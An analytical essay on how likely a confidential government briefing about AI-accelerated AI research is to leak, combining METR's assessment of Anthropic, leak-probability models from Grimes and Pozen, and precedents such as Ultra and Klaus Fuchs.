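# Leak risk and market effects when foreign governments are briefed on AI acceleration

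## What a foreign briefing on AI acceleration would reveal

AI acceleration means that AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Building a large AI model takes a lot of ordinary labour, such as writing code, choosing experiments, starting training runs and interpreting the results. A model that can do some of this work shortens the wait for the next model, which can do more of it. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes how this happened at the company. Staff at first copied short snippets of code from chatbots, then had agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) edit whole files, and now have agents that run code and pass hours of work to other agents. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic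 wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

Automating AI research does not guarantee faster progress. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, divides this research into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. It found that models are improving at both, with better evidence for engineering, where the length of task a model can handle doubles roughly every seven months. But the institute also said that full automation might only continue the existing trend. Data could run short, or gains in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, might not carry over to messier work. So a government that learns how much of a developer's research is automated still has to find out whether the models are improving faster.

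### Who would brief whom

Here, a briefing means one government confidentially telling another what it has learned. The United States is the most likely to give one, since Anthropic and OpenAI are American. The recipient could be an ally or a rival. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together to manage the risks of automated research, and that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to draw up guidelines for rapid capability growth. Either proposal would probably need something like a briefing on acceleration to get far.

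In a simple hypothetical case, a senior American official and two technical experts brief the British foreign secretary and the head of the UK's AI Security Institute. The foreign secretary's private secretary writes the note of the meeting. The institute's head needs engineers to judge whether the claim is credible. The prime minister's office will want to know, and so will the Treasury, because faster AI progress affects jobs, tax receipts and share prices. The administrators of the network that holds the note may also be able to read it. All of them now belong to the circle, meaning everyone who knows the secret at a given time. Some may already have known part of it. According to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a ministerial answer of 3 December, the institute has its own relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and tests leading models before their deployment. After a leak,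 an investigator would struggle to tell which channel it came through.

No briefing of this kind appears to be publicly known. The British answer mentions none, but a confidential briefing would leave little trace, so the lack of any mention doesn't show whether one has taken place.

Allies have spoken jointly about a related subject, the effect of frontier AI on cyber security. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) issued a statement signed by six officials from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They expected frontier models, the most capable of their day, to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both cyber attack and defence within months, not years. They advised company boards to patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, restrict access and rehearse for a breach. The statement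 doesn't mention AI speeding up AI research. The agencies did write that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months, but an official who knew about acceleration could have signed that sentence without revealing anything. The five governments can evidently agree on public wording about what frontier AI will do to their networks, but the statement doesn't show whether they have discussed the causes of its progress among themselves.

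### The fact of acceleration

A briefing can reveal that acceleration is happening, how fast it is, and how the developer achieves it. The first was largely public knowledge by December 2026.

In its 4 June essay, Anthropic said outright that AI was already speeding up AI development, citing as one example that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The news reached readers in China that month. On the financial site Wallstreetcn, 龙 reported in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发* (roughly, "Rare: an AI giant calls for a global pause in AI development") that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, and that staff estimated their output at about four times what it would be without AI tools. These are weak measures of progress, because code volume is little evidence of whether the code was worth writing and people are poor judges of their own productivity.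 But they do show how much work had shifted to AI.

In August there was still room to doubt that AI development was accelerating. IFP noted then that Anthropic's own benchmarks pointed to a new, steeper trend, while the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up. A study of Anthropic from the inside, which the nonprofit evaluator METR published on 5 November, removed much of that doubt. The Associated Press reported it the same day, in a story Scripps News ran as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Because the acceleration was by then public knowledge, an American official who told a foreign minister only that it was under way would have revealed only that the US government believed it.

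### The speed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public source on the pace of acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises its methods and figures. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They conducted around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

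The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

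That range is wide enough to affect planning. A capability that would have taken two years at the old pace would take about eighteen months at 1.3 times the speed, twelve at double and eight at triple. A ministry preparing its hospitals or power grid for AI-assisted attacks would act differently with eight months' notice than with eighteen. A briefing that narrowed the range would therefore be useful to the government receiving it and a target for theft, even though the middle of the range is public.

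Private reports on AI acceleration have revealed more than public ones before. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read. The private version put the central estimate just under two, and although the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true but didn't show how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's warning threshold by mid-July. A government with the private version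 would have known this about three months before everyone else.

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth at the old rate, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and even greater acceleration looks likely to follow. The company need only "observe or expect" the doubling. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not base this on observation of its current models.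 The filing gave no figure or date for the expected acceleration and did not specify which future models it meant.

In earlier drafts of the same filing, Anthropic warned on 26 October that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added on 2 November that this had already happened to it. A government that depends on the company's data faces the same delay, and may brief allies on a speed that is already out of date.

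Information about the speed of AI progress also seems unlikely to stay secret for long, because developers have begun to publish measurements voluntarily. In November OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's pretraining loss over time, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer did the same in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan remarked that labs rarely share such data, and until that autumn a cautious official might have classified it. The loss curves leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so they show only part of how fast AI is advancing.

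### The method

Anthropic kept private how it achieves the acceleration. The company had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still name the types of evidence it had seen, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its list: metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each, scores of unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. The public text omits key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks.

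The forecasts on that list concern speed, yet Anthropic withheld them along with the technical material, presumably because a competitor could learn from them which line of work is succeeding. A briefer who wants to share the speed of progress but not the methods behind it will not always be able to separate the two.

A foreign minister who hears from Washington that progress has doubled will probably ask for proof. Without it, the minister has to rely on Washington's judgement, just as METR admitted that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Much of the proof would help a competing developer, so the briefer comes under pressure to disclose more than is needed to convey the message.

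Anthropic and the British Parliament had a similar exchange in public. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked the company for the unredacted METR report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but acknowledged that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December, arguing that a good reason not to publish material does not justify withholding it from a committee that will not publish it. That argument is sound if the committee can keep the material secret, but White's letter had not said whether Anthropic thought it could.

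It is also unclear whether the US government has this material. Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, which suggests that at least Congress did not have it in early November. An American briefing in December 2026 might therefore have contained little about method.

### Four ways out

A leak is any unauthorised spread of the secret. The secret can reach the press, a foreign intelligence service or a trader, each of whom wants something different. A recipient can also reveal the secret without telling anyone.

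The fact of acceleration and its speed are the layers most exposed to a press leak, because "twice as fast" fits in a headline. Once the story runs, everybody learns of it at the same time, including the government that gave the briefing. Officials do discuss the background to confidential matters with reporters. In the week of the Five Eyes statement, unnamed officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that the quick rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the agencies' urgency, a reason the statement does not give. They may well have had permission, so the episode shows only how soon the background to a joint statement can be published.

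Espionage is less visible, and its natural target is the method behind the acceleration. A briefing paper on that method puts a copy of a company's most valuable knowledge on a foreign government's network, where the company's own defences cannot protect it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic had already put off its next training run by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Its chief executive said no particular incident prompted the delay. Rivals also have other routes. Axios recalled that in February Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of training their models on Claude's answers, collected through thousands of accounts. A spy service would weigh the difficulty of stealing a briefing paper against easier routes like that one.

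Anyone in the circle with a brokerage account, or a friend they tell, could trade on the information, even if nothing is published and no foreign power is involved. Anthropic put its threshold determination in a prospectus, which suggests that it thought investors might care. Investors do respond to this sort of news. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had set out Anthropic's planned Nasdaq listing, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news of its pause. The shares might as easily have fallen, because the pause delayed a flagship product. An insider can therefore know the secret and still lose money trading on it, but the trade itself may move the price and alert people who were never told.

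Unintended confirmation is the hardest of the four to police, because the person responsible may have followed every rule. Confirmation is evidence from an authoritative source that a suspected fact is true, even if the source gives no details. In November a British MP, David Reed, asked whether the foreign secretary had discussed Anthropic's pause and proposed US powers to halt AI development with American counterparts. The reply that UK Parliament published says that Britain engages regularly with the United States on AI, that G7 foreign ministers considered AI safety risks in November, and that the government is watching developments closely. It neither confirms nor denies the talks Reed asked about. Such an answer protects a secret only if ministers give it every time, including when there is nothing to hide. A flat "no" in October followed by "we engage regularly" in December would suggest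 to a careful reader that talks had begun. Conduct can also confirm a suspicion, for instance if a ministry suddenly buys computing power on a scale it had dismissed a month before, or its AI advisers cancel their leave and fly to Washington.

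## How leak probability grows with the number of people told

Each person who joins the circle brings another chance of a leak, and brings it again every month until the secret comes out or stops mattering. The simplest way to add up these chances assumes that everyone has the same small probability p of leaking in a given month (the leak rate), and that nobody's conduct affects anybody else's. One person then keeps quiet for a month with probability 1 − p. Two people both keep quiet with probability (1 − p)², and N people all keep quiet for T months with probability (1 − p)^(NT). The chance that at least one of them leaks is whatever remains:

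1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

The probability of a leak depends only on NT, the number of people multiplied by the time they hold the secret, so person-months are a convenient unit of exposure. Sixty people who hold a secret for one month are as likely to leak it as ten people who hold it for six months.

This example assumes that each person who knows the secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it each month, a rate chosen because it is a round number. If 60 people in Washington and at the developer know the secret for three months, that makes 180 person-months and a chance of about 16% that it leaks. If the United States also briefs five governments at the start, and 40 people in each come to know, the total rises to 260 people and 780 person-months, and the chance of a leak is about 54%. If the same 260 people have to keep the secret for only a week, the chance is about 6%.

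The risk rises almost in proportion to person-months at first, then levels off because the secret can be exposed only once. At this rate, the chance of a leak reaches 50% at about 693 person-months, which 260 people accumulate in roughly 80 days. How long people know the secret matters as much as how many know it. If the five governments learn it only at the start of the third and last month, they add 200 person-months instead of 600, and the chance of a leak is about 32%.

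Governments will not all leak at the same rate. If officials in one of the five governments each leak at ten times the assumed rate, or 1% a month, the chance of a leak within three months rises to about 84.5%. That government's 40 officials are less than a sixth of the people who know, but they account for about 1.2 of the 1.9 expected leaks. Leaving them out lowers the chance to 48%, while leaving out one of the other four governments lowers it only to 83%. A sender who could identify the leaky government would therefore reduce the risk far more by leaving it out than by trimming every list a little.

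All of these figures depend on p. If p is a tenth of the assumed rate, the risk of a leak over the 780 person-months is 7.5%, and if p is ten times the assumed rate, a leak is practically certain.

### Grimes's estimate of the leak rate

The best-known attempt to measure p comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, published in the journal PLOS ONE, asked how long a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer could have stayed secret. His formula is

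L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here L is the chance of exposure within t years, and p is now the chance that one person leaks in a year. Ross derives the formula step by step in *Can You Keep a Secret?*. If N people each keep quiet for a year with probability 1 − p, φ is the probability that at least one of them leaks that year. Grimes treats φ as the average number of leaks per year and puts it into the Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare events that happen independently. The chance of no leak in t years is then e^(−tφ), so L = 1 − e^(−tφ).

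Grimes's formula closely matches the basic one when leaks are rare, but not for very large groups, because φ is a probability and cannot exceed one, however many people know. His formula therefore takes at least about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. This is why his moon-landing conspiracy, with 411,000 members, takes 3.7 years to reach that level, and his cancer conspiracy, with 714,000, still takes 3.2. A briefing would involve far fewer people, so the flaw matters little here.

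Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. The first was PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. The third was the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic tests. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and worked backwards to the lowest p that would fit. The last column below applies each rate to the 260 people and three months of the worked example.

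| Secret | People counted | Years to exposure | Leaks per million people per year | Chance that the briefing leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 | 0.03% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 | 0.03% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 | 1.5% |

Grimes used the lowest rate, roughly 4 in a million per person per year, for his main results. That rate makes the briefing look almost perfectly safe, with about a 1 in 3,800 chance of a leak. It also implies that Washington could tell 50,000 people and the risk of a leak over three months would stay under 5%. The rate in the worked example, about 1.2% a year, is about 2,900 times higher.

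Within days of publication, readers found a mathematical mistake. Jonathan Jones, commenting as nmrqip (2016) in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that Grimes had applied a formula for constant risk to groups whose members gradually die. The resulting curves showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling, although a secret that has been exposed cannot become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced tφ with an integral, which adds up the risk over each moment as the group changes size. His results for groups of constant size did not change. The corrected version is the right one to use for a briefing because the group that knows grows as aides and analysts join it. Counting person-months month by month approximates this integral.

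The small number of cases is harder to fix. In the same exchange, Martin Robbins objected that nobody could draw a general value of p from three cases, one of which gave a value more than 50 times higher than the others. The paper's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had cautiously used the lowest. That was cautious for Grimes, who wanted to show that even discreet conspirators would be found out. But it is the least cautious choice for a government deciding whether a briefing is safe, because it gives the lowest estimate of the leak risk.

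Another objection is that the estimate may be too high, because Grimes used only three cases and all were secrets that had come out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that nobody can count the secrets that people have kept, so nobody knows what share of all secrets gets out. Grimes accepted that his choice of cases might inflate p, but thought his high estimates of how many people knew each secret more than made up for it.

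Hagen also notes that a leak does not always expose anything. Lloyd Jowers confessed to a small part in the killing of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies. A civil jury agreed, but the government dismissed the matter and the press paid it little attention. A conspiracy that needs only public disbelief can survive a leak like this. The secrecy of a briefing on AI acceleration can fail with much less publicity, since one remark to a trader or a foreign intelligence officer may be enough. Grimes's cases include only leaks that convinced the public, so his rates do not count leaks of this kind.

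### From whole workforces to senior officials

Grimes counted everyone who worked for the organisation concerned. His figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, and he acknowledged that probably far fewer people knew about the programme. If 300 knew, the leak rate per person is about a hundred times higher.

The FBI case shows how much the estimate depends on this choice. Grimes mentions that 28 analysts specialised in the discredited hair comparisons. If only they held the secret for six years, it had an even chance of exposure over 168 person-years. At that rate, the briefing in the worked example, which amounts to 65 person-years, would have about a 24% chance of leaking, against 1.5% if all 500 forensic staff are counted. Twenty-eight is probably too few, because the whistle-blower, Frederic Whitehurst, exposed problems across the whole department, which was Grimes's reason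 for using 500. But if 28 is used, the assumed rate of 0.1% a month looks only about three times too high, rather than thousands of times as before.

Senior officials also leak for different reasons than whistleblowers do. Snowden, Whitehurst and Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, all revealed what they believed to be wrongdoing. A foreign minister who hears that AI progress has doubled has no wrongdoing to report but may have other reasons to talk. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen 2013), a study of leaks from the US executive branch, lists the usual motives: to feel important, to win a reporter's goodwill, to embarrass a colleague, to test the public's reaction, or to help or hurt a policy. Former officials and scholars give most weight to the last. An official who wants AI development paused, for example, has a reason to leak an alarming figure.

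Pozen reports that journalists and insiders consistently say most leaks come from near the top of government. Career civil servants have few press contacts and much to lose, while political appointees deal with reporters constantly and often regard leaks as a nuisance at worst. In a Harvard survey from the mid-1980s, 42% of current and former senior officials said they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak to the press. The researchers took this as an admission of having leaked, and thought the true share was higher. But only half of those approached replied, and the survey did not ask about classified information.

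The survey can serve as a rough check on the worked example. If the respondents had held senior posts for five years on average (another assumption), 42% implies a chance of about 0.9% a month of leaking anything at all. The rate for any single secret must be lower, since senior officials know many. For the example's 0.1% to be right, about one leak in nine would have to concern the briefing. That share would be high for a routine diplomatic note but is easier to believe for a briefing on how soon AI might transform the economy, though the survey can't settle the question.

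Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who distinguished people who keep secrets for a living from talkative political operatives. If Prouty was right, a briefing that stays among intelligence officers is less likely to leak than one of the same size that reaches ministers' political advisers, and using a single p for the whole circle ignores this difference.

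### Why governments tolerate leaks

A low risk of punishment probably keeps the leak rate up. A Senate committee counted 147 disclosures of classified information in eight American newspapers in the first half of 1986. Yet Pozen counted only about a dozen federal prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after the Espionage Act of 1917. Between 2005 and 2009, agencies referred an average of 37 leaks a year to the Justice Department, which opened an investigation into about one in seven. Even among leaks that officials had referred or publicly documented, fewer than 0.3% led to an indictment.

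The usual explanation for why few leakers are prosecuted is that they are hard to catch and that a trial may reveal more secrets. Pozen thinks the executive also tolerates leaks because they are useful to it. A president's staff often want to release information without taking responsibility for it, and such a "plant" works only if readers can't tell it from a real leak. If every real leak led to a prosecution, readers would know that any anonymous story without one was a plant, so some real leaks have to go unpunished. Tolerance also placates Congress and the press, who might otherwise demand more formal openness. Many disclosures fall between plants and leaks because the official was neither clearly permitted nor clearly forbidden to make them. Pozen calls these "pleaks".

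Sagar (2013), in a reply to Pozen, puts more weight on constraint, arguing that leaks persist because law and technology make them hard to stop and because strong public feeling limits what elected leaders can do about them. If Pozen is right, a president who truly wanted a briefing kept secret could lower the leak rate by making clear that leaks would not be tolerated this time, but the president could do much less if Sagar is right. The large number of leaks fits both accounts. Pozen's argument that administrations choose to tolerate leaks is stronger for small penalties, such as lost access or a stalled career, which an administration can impose without a court and which he says have largely replaced formal discipline.

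Neither account covers the five foreign governments in much depth. Pozen finds that British and American practice on leaks has largely converged, despite Britain's harsher law, but the US government still cannot demote a British minister's adviser. It also cannot easily stop a newspaper that already has the story, because the American constitution protects publishers far more than their sources. Editors do sometimes delay a story or drop details when officials warn of harm. That could keep a technical detail out of print, but editors probably want to print a headline figure most of all.

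### When leaks are not independent

The basic formula assumes that each person's chance of leaking is independent of everyone else's and constant over time. Grimes's follow-up, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, states this assumption and calls the process memoryless, meaning that the chance of a leak next month doesn't depend on what happened in earlier months. Real groups differ from this assumption in several ways, some of which raise the risk while others lower it.

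When officials keep documents on a shared computer system, one breach can expose them all. Chelsea Manning, a junior soldier, gave WikiLeaks 250,000 American diplomatic cables, including many that Manning had no part in writing. Suppose each of the six governments in the example keeps its briefing papers on one network, and each network has a 1% chance a month of losing them to a thief or a disaffected administrator. The chance of a leak over three months then rises from 54% to about 62%, even if every official behaves as before. This added risk depends on the number of networks. Briefing the first person in a new government adds a network, while briefing the fortieth adds only the risk that this person will leak.

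Pozen's evidence suggests that senior officials and lower-ranking staff leak different material. Reporters will believe senior officials without documents, so these officials have little need to hand any over. Pozen knew of no senior American policymaker accused of unlawfully releasing thousands of pages. The mass releases came from people with less authority but wide access. An official can reveal the speed of AI progress in conversation, but a usable account of how a developer achieved it would probably require files. For a government trying to protect the method, system administrators are therefore a greater concern than ministers.

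Leaks also provoke other leaks. The Harvard survey found that officials often justified leaking as a way to correct false or misleading information. If one official tells a newspaper that progress has doubled, another may reply that the increase is nearer 30% and explain why, which reveals more than the first leak did. The formula gives only the probability of the first leak, so it leaves out the damage from later ones, which may be greater.

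For a given average p, uncertainty about p lowers the chance of a leak. Suppose officials think the rate is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19% a month. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak over 780 person-months falls from 54% to about 42%, midway between 7.5% and 77%. This is because at the higher rate there is often more than one leak, and one is enough to expose the secret. After three months without a leak, the odds favour the lower rate by about four to one. But this inference works only for leaks that would be noticed, so three months without press reports is poor evidence that no spy has read the file.

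A foreign cabinet may also decide collectively that it gains from publicity, in which case the risk of a leak depends on that one decision rather than on forty people acting separately. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) described this possibility in the case of a document on Iran's nuclear programme, which officials with their own interest in the dispute passed to the Associated Press. A sender can learn very little about this risk by multiplying individual leak rates, and would do better to ask what the recipient stands to gain.

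Finally, reporters can assemble what looks like a leak from public documents and scattered remarks, and Pozen notes that angry officials often mistake such a story for a betrayal. This would be an easy mistake to make with AI acceleration, because so much about it is already public. A government that cut off an ally over such a story would lose a partner without making the secret any safer.

### Why states share or withhold intelligence

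Walsh's *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* explains why a sender usually can't find out each recipient's leak rate before briefing them. A recipient may pass the information to a third country because that suits its interests, or it may employ someone who secretly works for another state. Both are hard to detect, since intelligence agencies hide their work even from partners. Fear of a bad reputation discourages cheating less in intelligence sharing than in many other agreements between states, because publicly accusing a partner reveals something about what the two had shared.

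A CIA-published review of Walsh's later book describes intelligence as a commodity whose seller can't be sure the buyer will protect it and whose buyer can't be sure it is true. The buyer's doubt raises the seller's risk, because each expert a doubtful minister consults adds person-months in which the secret could leak.

Walsh lists five ways to limit the danger. States can share only where their interests agree, define exactly what they will share, monitor the partner, attach penalties to a breach, or help reorganise the partner's security services. The last three create what Walsh calls hierarchy, in which a dominant state supervises a weaker one in return for aid, protection or intelligence. Walsh finds such arrangements between the United States and Britain early in the cold war, and stronger ones with West Germany, which Washington trusted less. Hierarchy would explain how states can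 share intelligence with partners they are wary of.

The evidence for hierarchy is disputed. Bock's *Bilateral Intelligence Cooperation* tested the explanation on two relationships and found little support for it in either. A competing explanation, that democracies share more deeply with governments they recognise as fellow democracies, did better. Both explanations imply that briefing London would be easier than briefing Beijing. Only Walsh's account implies that the United States could make a doubtful partner safer by supervising it, and China would be very unlikely to accept American inspectors in its ministries. With a rival, the sender can therefore use only the first two measures, which both limit what it tells.

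A government that withholds details may not be believed. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* studies governments deciding whether to reveal another state's violation of international rules. Disclosure can help to punish the violator, but it can also let others change their behaviour in ways that hurt the discloser ("adaptation costs"). A government facing both effects has a "disclosure dilemma". Removing the sensitive details reduces the harm but also gives others less reason to believe the claim. In 1962, American photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba won support for President Kennedy at home and put pressure on Moscow. A CIA memorandum the next year concluded that the Soviets would now know exactly which mistakes to avoid.

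AI acceleration fits this theory imperfectly, because speeding up research breaks no international rule. The benefit of disclosure would be a warning, and the adaptation cost would be a rival developer copying the method. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that an international organisation can ease the problem if it can keep secrets, because it can examine the evidence in private and act on it without sharing the details. METR's assessment of Anthropic worked in much the same way. In their book, Carnegie and Carson found that secrets were often surprisingly well protected in bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Trade Organization, which can restrict access to small groups and reward discretion. So a low leak rate seems possible across national borders, at least among staff whose careers depend on keeping secrets, though cabinet ministers'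 careers rarely do.

Even a perfectly discreet recipient might not get a briefing. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that revealing violations can weaken the international order by making cheating look common and other states look more threatening. Enforcers who understand this withhold some of what they know. By analogy, even if p were zero, an American president might say nothing to Beijing about acceleration because the news could frighten China into speeding up its own programme.

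Carnegie and Carson point out that disclosure does little harm when the sensitive part is likely to be exposed anyway. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the developer itself will publish the information within three months. Briefing the five governments then raises the total chance of early exposure from about 83% to 91%, compared with a rise from 16% to 54% when the briefing circle is the only source of risk. Information about the speed of AI progress may already be close to this likely to come out, because developers publish measurements of it, but a sender sharing Anthropic's methods would have to assume nearly the full rise from 16% to 54%.

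## What happened when governments shared secrets with other governments

The estimated leak rates come mostly from secrets that a single government kept from its own public. A briefing on AI acceleration would share a secret with another government, and governments have done this often enough to provide useful precedents. For each case, it helps to ask how many people knew, how long the secret had to last, what leaked and through whom, and what the sharing achieved. None of the cases involves AI, but the design of the atomic bomb is a fair stand-in for the method behind acceleration, and a warning about troop movements is closer to the fact that AI is accelerating and how fast.

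### Ultra

Ultra was the British name for the intelligence the Allies got from reading the more important enemy ciphers in the Second World War, above all those German forces produced on the Enigma machine. *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993) puts the staff of Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, at about 120 in 1939 and about 7,000 at the start of 1944. Hinsley had worked there and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. Many of the 7,000 never broke a cipher, but all had to keep the secret. If each had leaked at the rate of 0.1% a month assumed earlier, there would have been about seven leaks a month.

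Other governments also knew part of the secret. Deutsch recounts in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret* that Polish codebreakers read about three-quarters of all Enigma messages for a time in the late 1930s. After Germany overran Poland, they moved to a French station near Paris, which exchanged technical data and deciphered messages with Bletchley. When France fell in June 1940, some of the people who knew that Enigma had weaknesses were therefore in a defeated country. The Americans joined later, after entering the war in late 1941.

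Thousands of people protected the Ultra secret, and the British kept the source from nearly everyone who used the results. According to The Open University's *The Bletchley Park connection*, they shared Ultra only with the highest army commanders on each front. Churchill called it "Boniface" so that an enemy who saw the name would suspect a very well-placed spy. The Germans investigated their ciphers from time to time, and the Italians warned them, but the Germans trusted their machines. Hinsley thought that any confirmation of their suspicions would have led them to make the ciphers safe, which would have been difficult but possible.

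The rewards were large. In the four months to June 1941, German submarines sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month. Bletchley then began reading naval Enigma messages almost as fast as the Germans sent them, and the navy routed convoys around the submarines. Sinkings averaged 120,000 tons a month for the rest of the year. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) cites an estimate that this saved about 350 ships.

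Ultra, Britain's intelligence from decrypted enemy messages, stayed secret from Germany but not from the Soviet Union. Two days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the head of British intelligence asked Churchill whether to send Stalin summaries of the decrypts with their source hidden. Churchill agreed, "Providing no risks are run", according to the International Churchill Society (2013). But John Cairncross, a translator at Bletchley, was also giving Soviet intelligence the decrypts themselves, from Tunny, a German cipher machine more sophisticated than Enigma. NSA's *History Today* (2015) says this material probably helped the Soviets prepare for the German offensive at Kursk in 1943. Churchill had also sent warnings of the offensive, but Cairncross's were more detailed, and Stalin trusted covert sources more. Investigators found papers implicating Cairncross only after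 two other Soviet spies fled Britain in 1951.

Stalin's preference for stolen information is relevant to anyone who plans to brief a rival on the speed of AI progress without including the proof. The rival may use the summary to decide what to steal, and may trust only the stolen version.

Shared information also leaked during the war through weak ciphers, without anyone being disloyal or indiscreet. From January to June 1942 the Germans read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo, which helped Rommel in the desert. Until the end of that year they also had some success reading a British naval cipher that the Americans also used for escorting convoys.

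Ultra stayed secret for almost three decades after the war. A few French and German publications claimed that the Allies had read German messages, but they mixed this with dubious sensational stories, and historians ignored them. Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer, published much of the story in 1973, but few people in Britain or America noticed because he wrote in French. It caused a sensation a year later, when the former RAF officer F. W. Winterbotham told it in English. The secret had technically been out for most of this time, but it held because nobody with authority had confirmed it.

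### Klaus Fuchs and the Quebec Agreement

In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which combined British and American work on the atomic bomb. Neither country could pass information to a third party without the other's consent, an early form of the rule known as originator control. British scientists then joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a refugee physicist from Germany who had become a British subject and had been spying for the Soviet Union since 1941.

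Fuchs reached New York in December 1943 and moved in the summer of 1944 to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In June 1945 he gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb, so Moscow already had it when Truman hinted at the weapon to Stalin at Potsdam in July. More than 100,000 people worked on the project, most without knowing its purpose. The British group at Los Alamos had only about two dozen members, but they worked on the bomb's design. American officials had largely relied on Britain's assurance that Fuchs was not a security risk.

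Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union for about eight years. American codebreakers found evidence against him in old Soviet telegrams in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb that closely copied the American design. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two, although nobody can know for certain how long it would have taken without the spies.

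Leaving the British out would have denied Moscow Fuchs's account of Los Alamos, but it wouldn't have made the laboratory secure. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, independently gave the Soviets information about the same bomb. The Americans would also have lost a strong team of scientists, including Fuchs, who did valuable work on the design. The promise about third parties bound the two governments but didn't stop Fuchs, who had already decided to break it.

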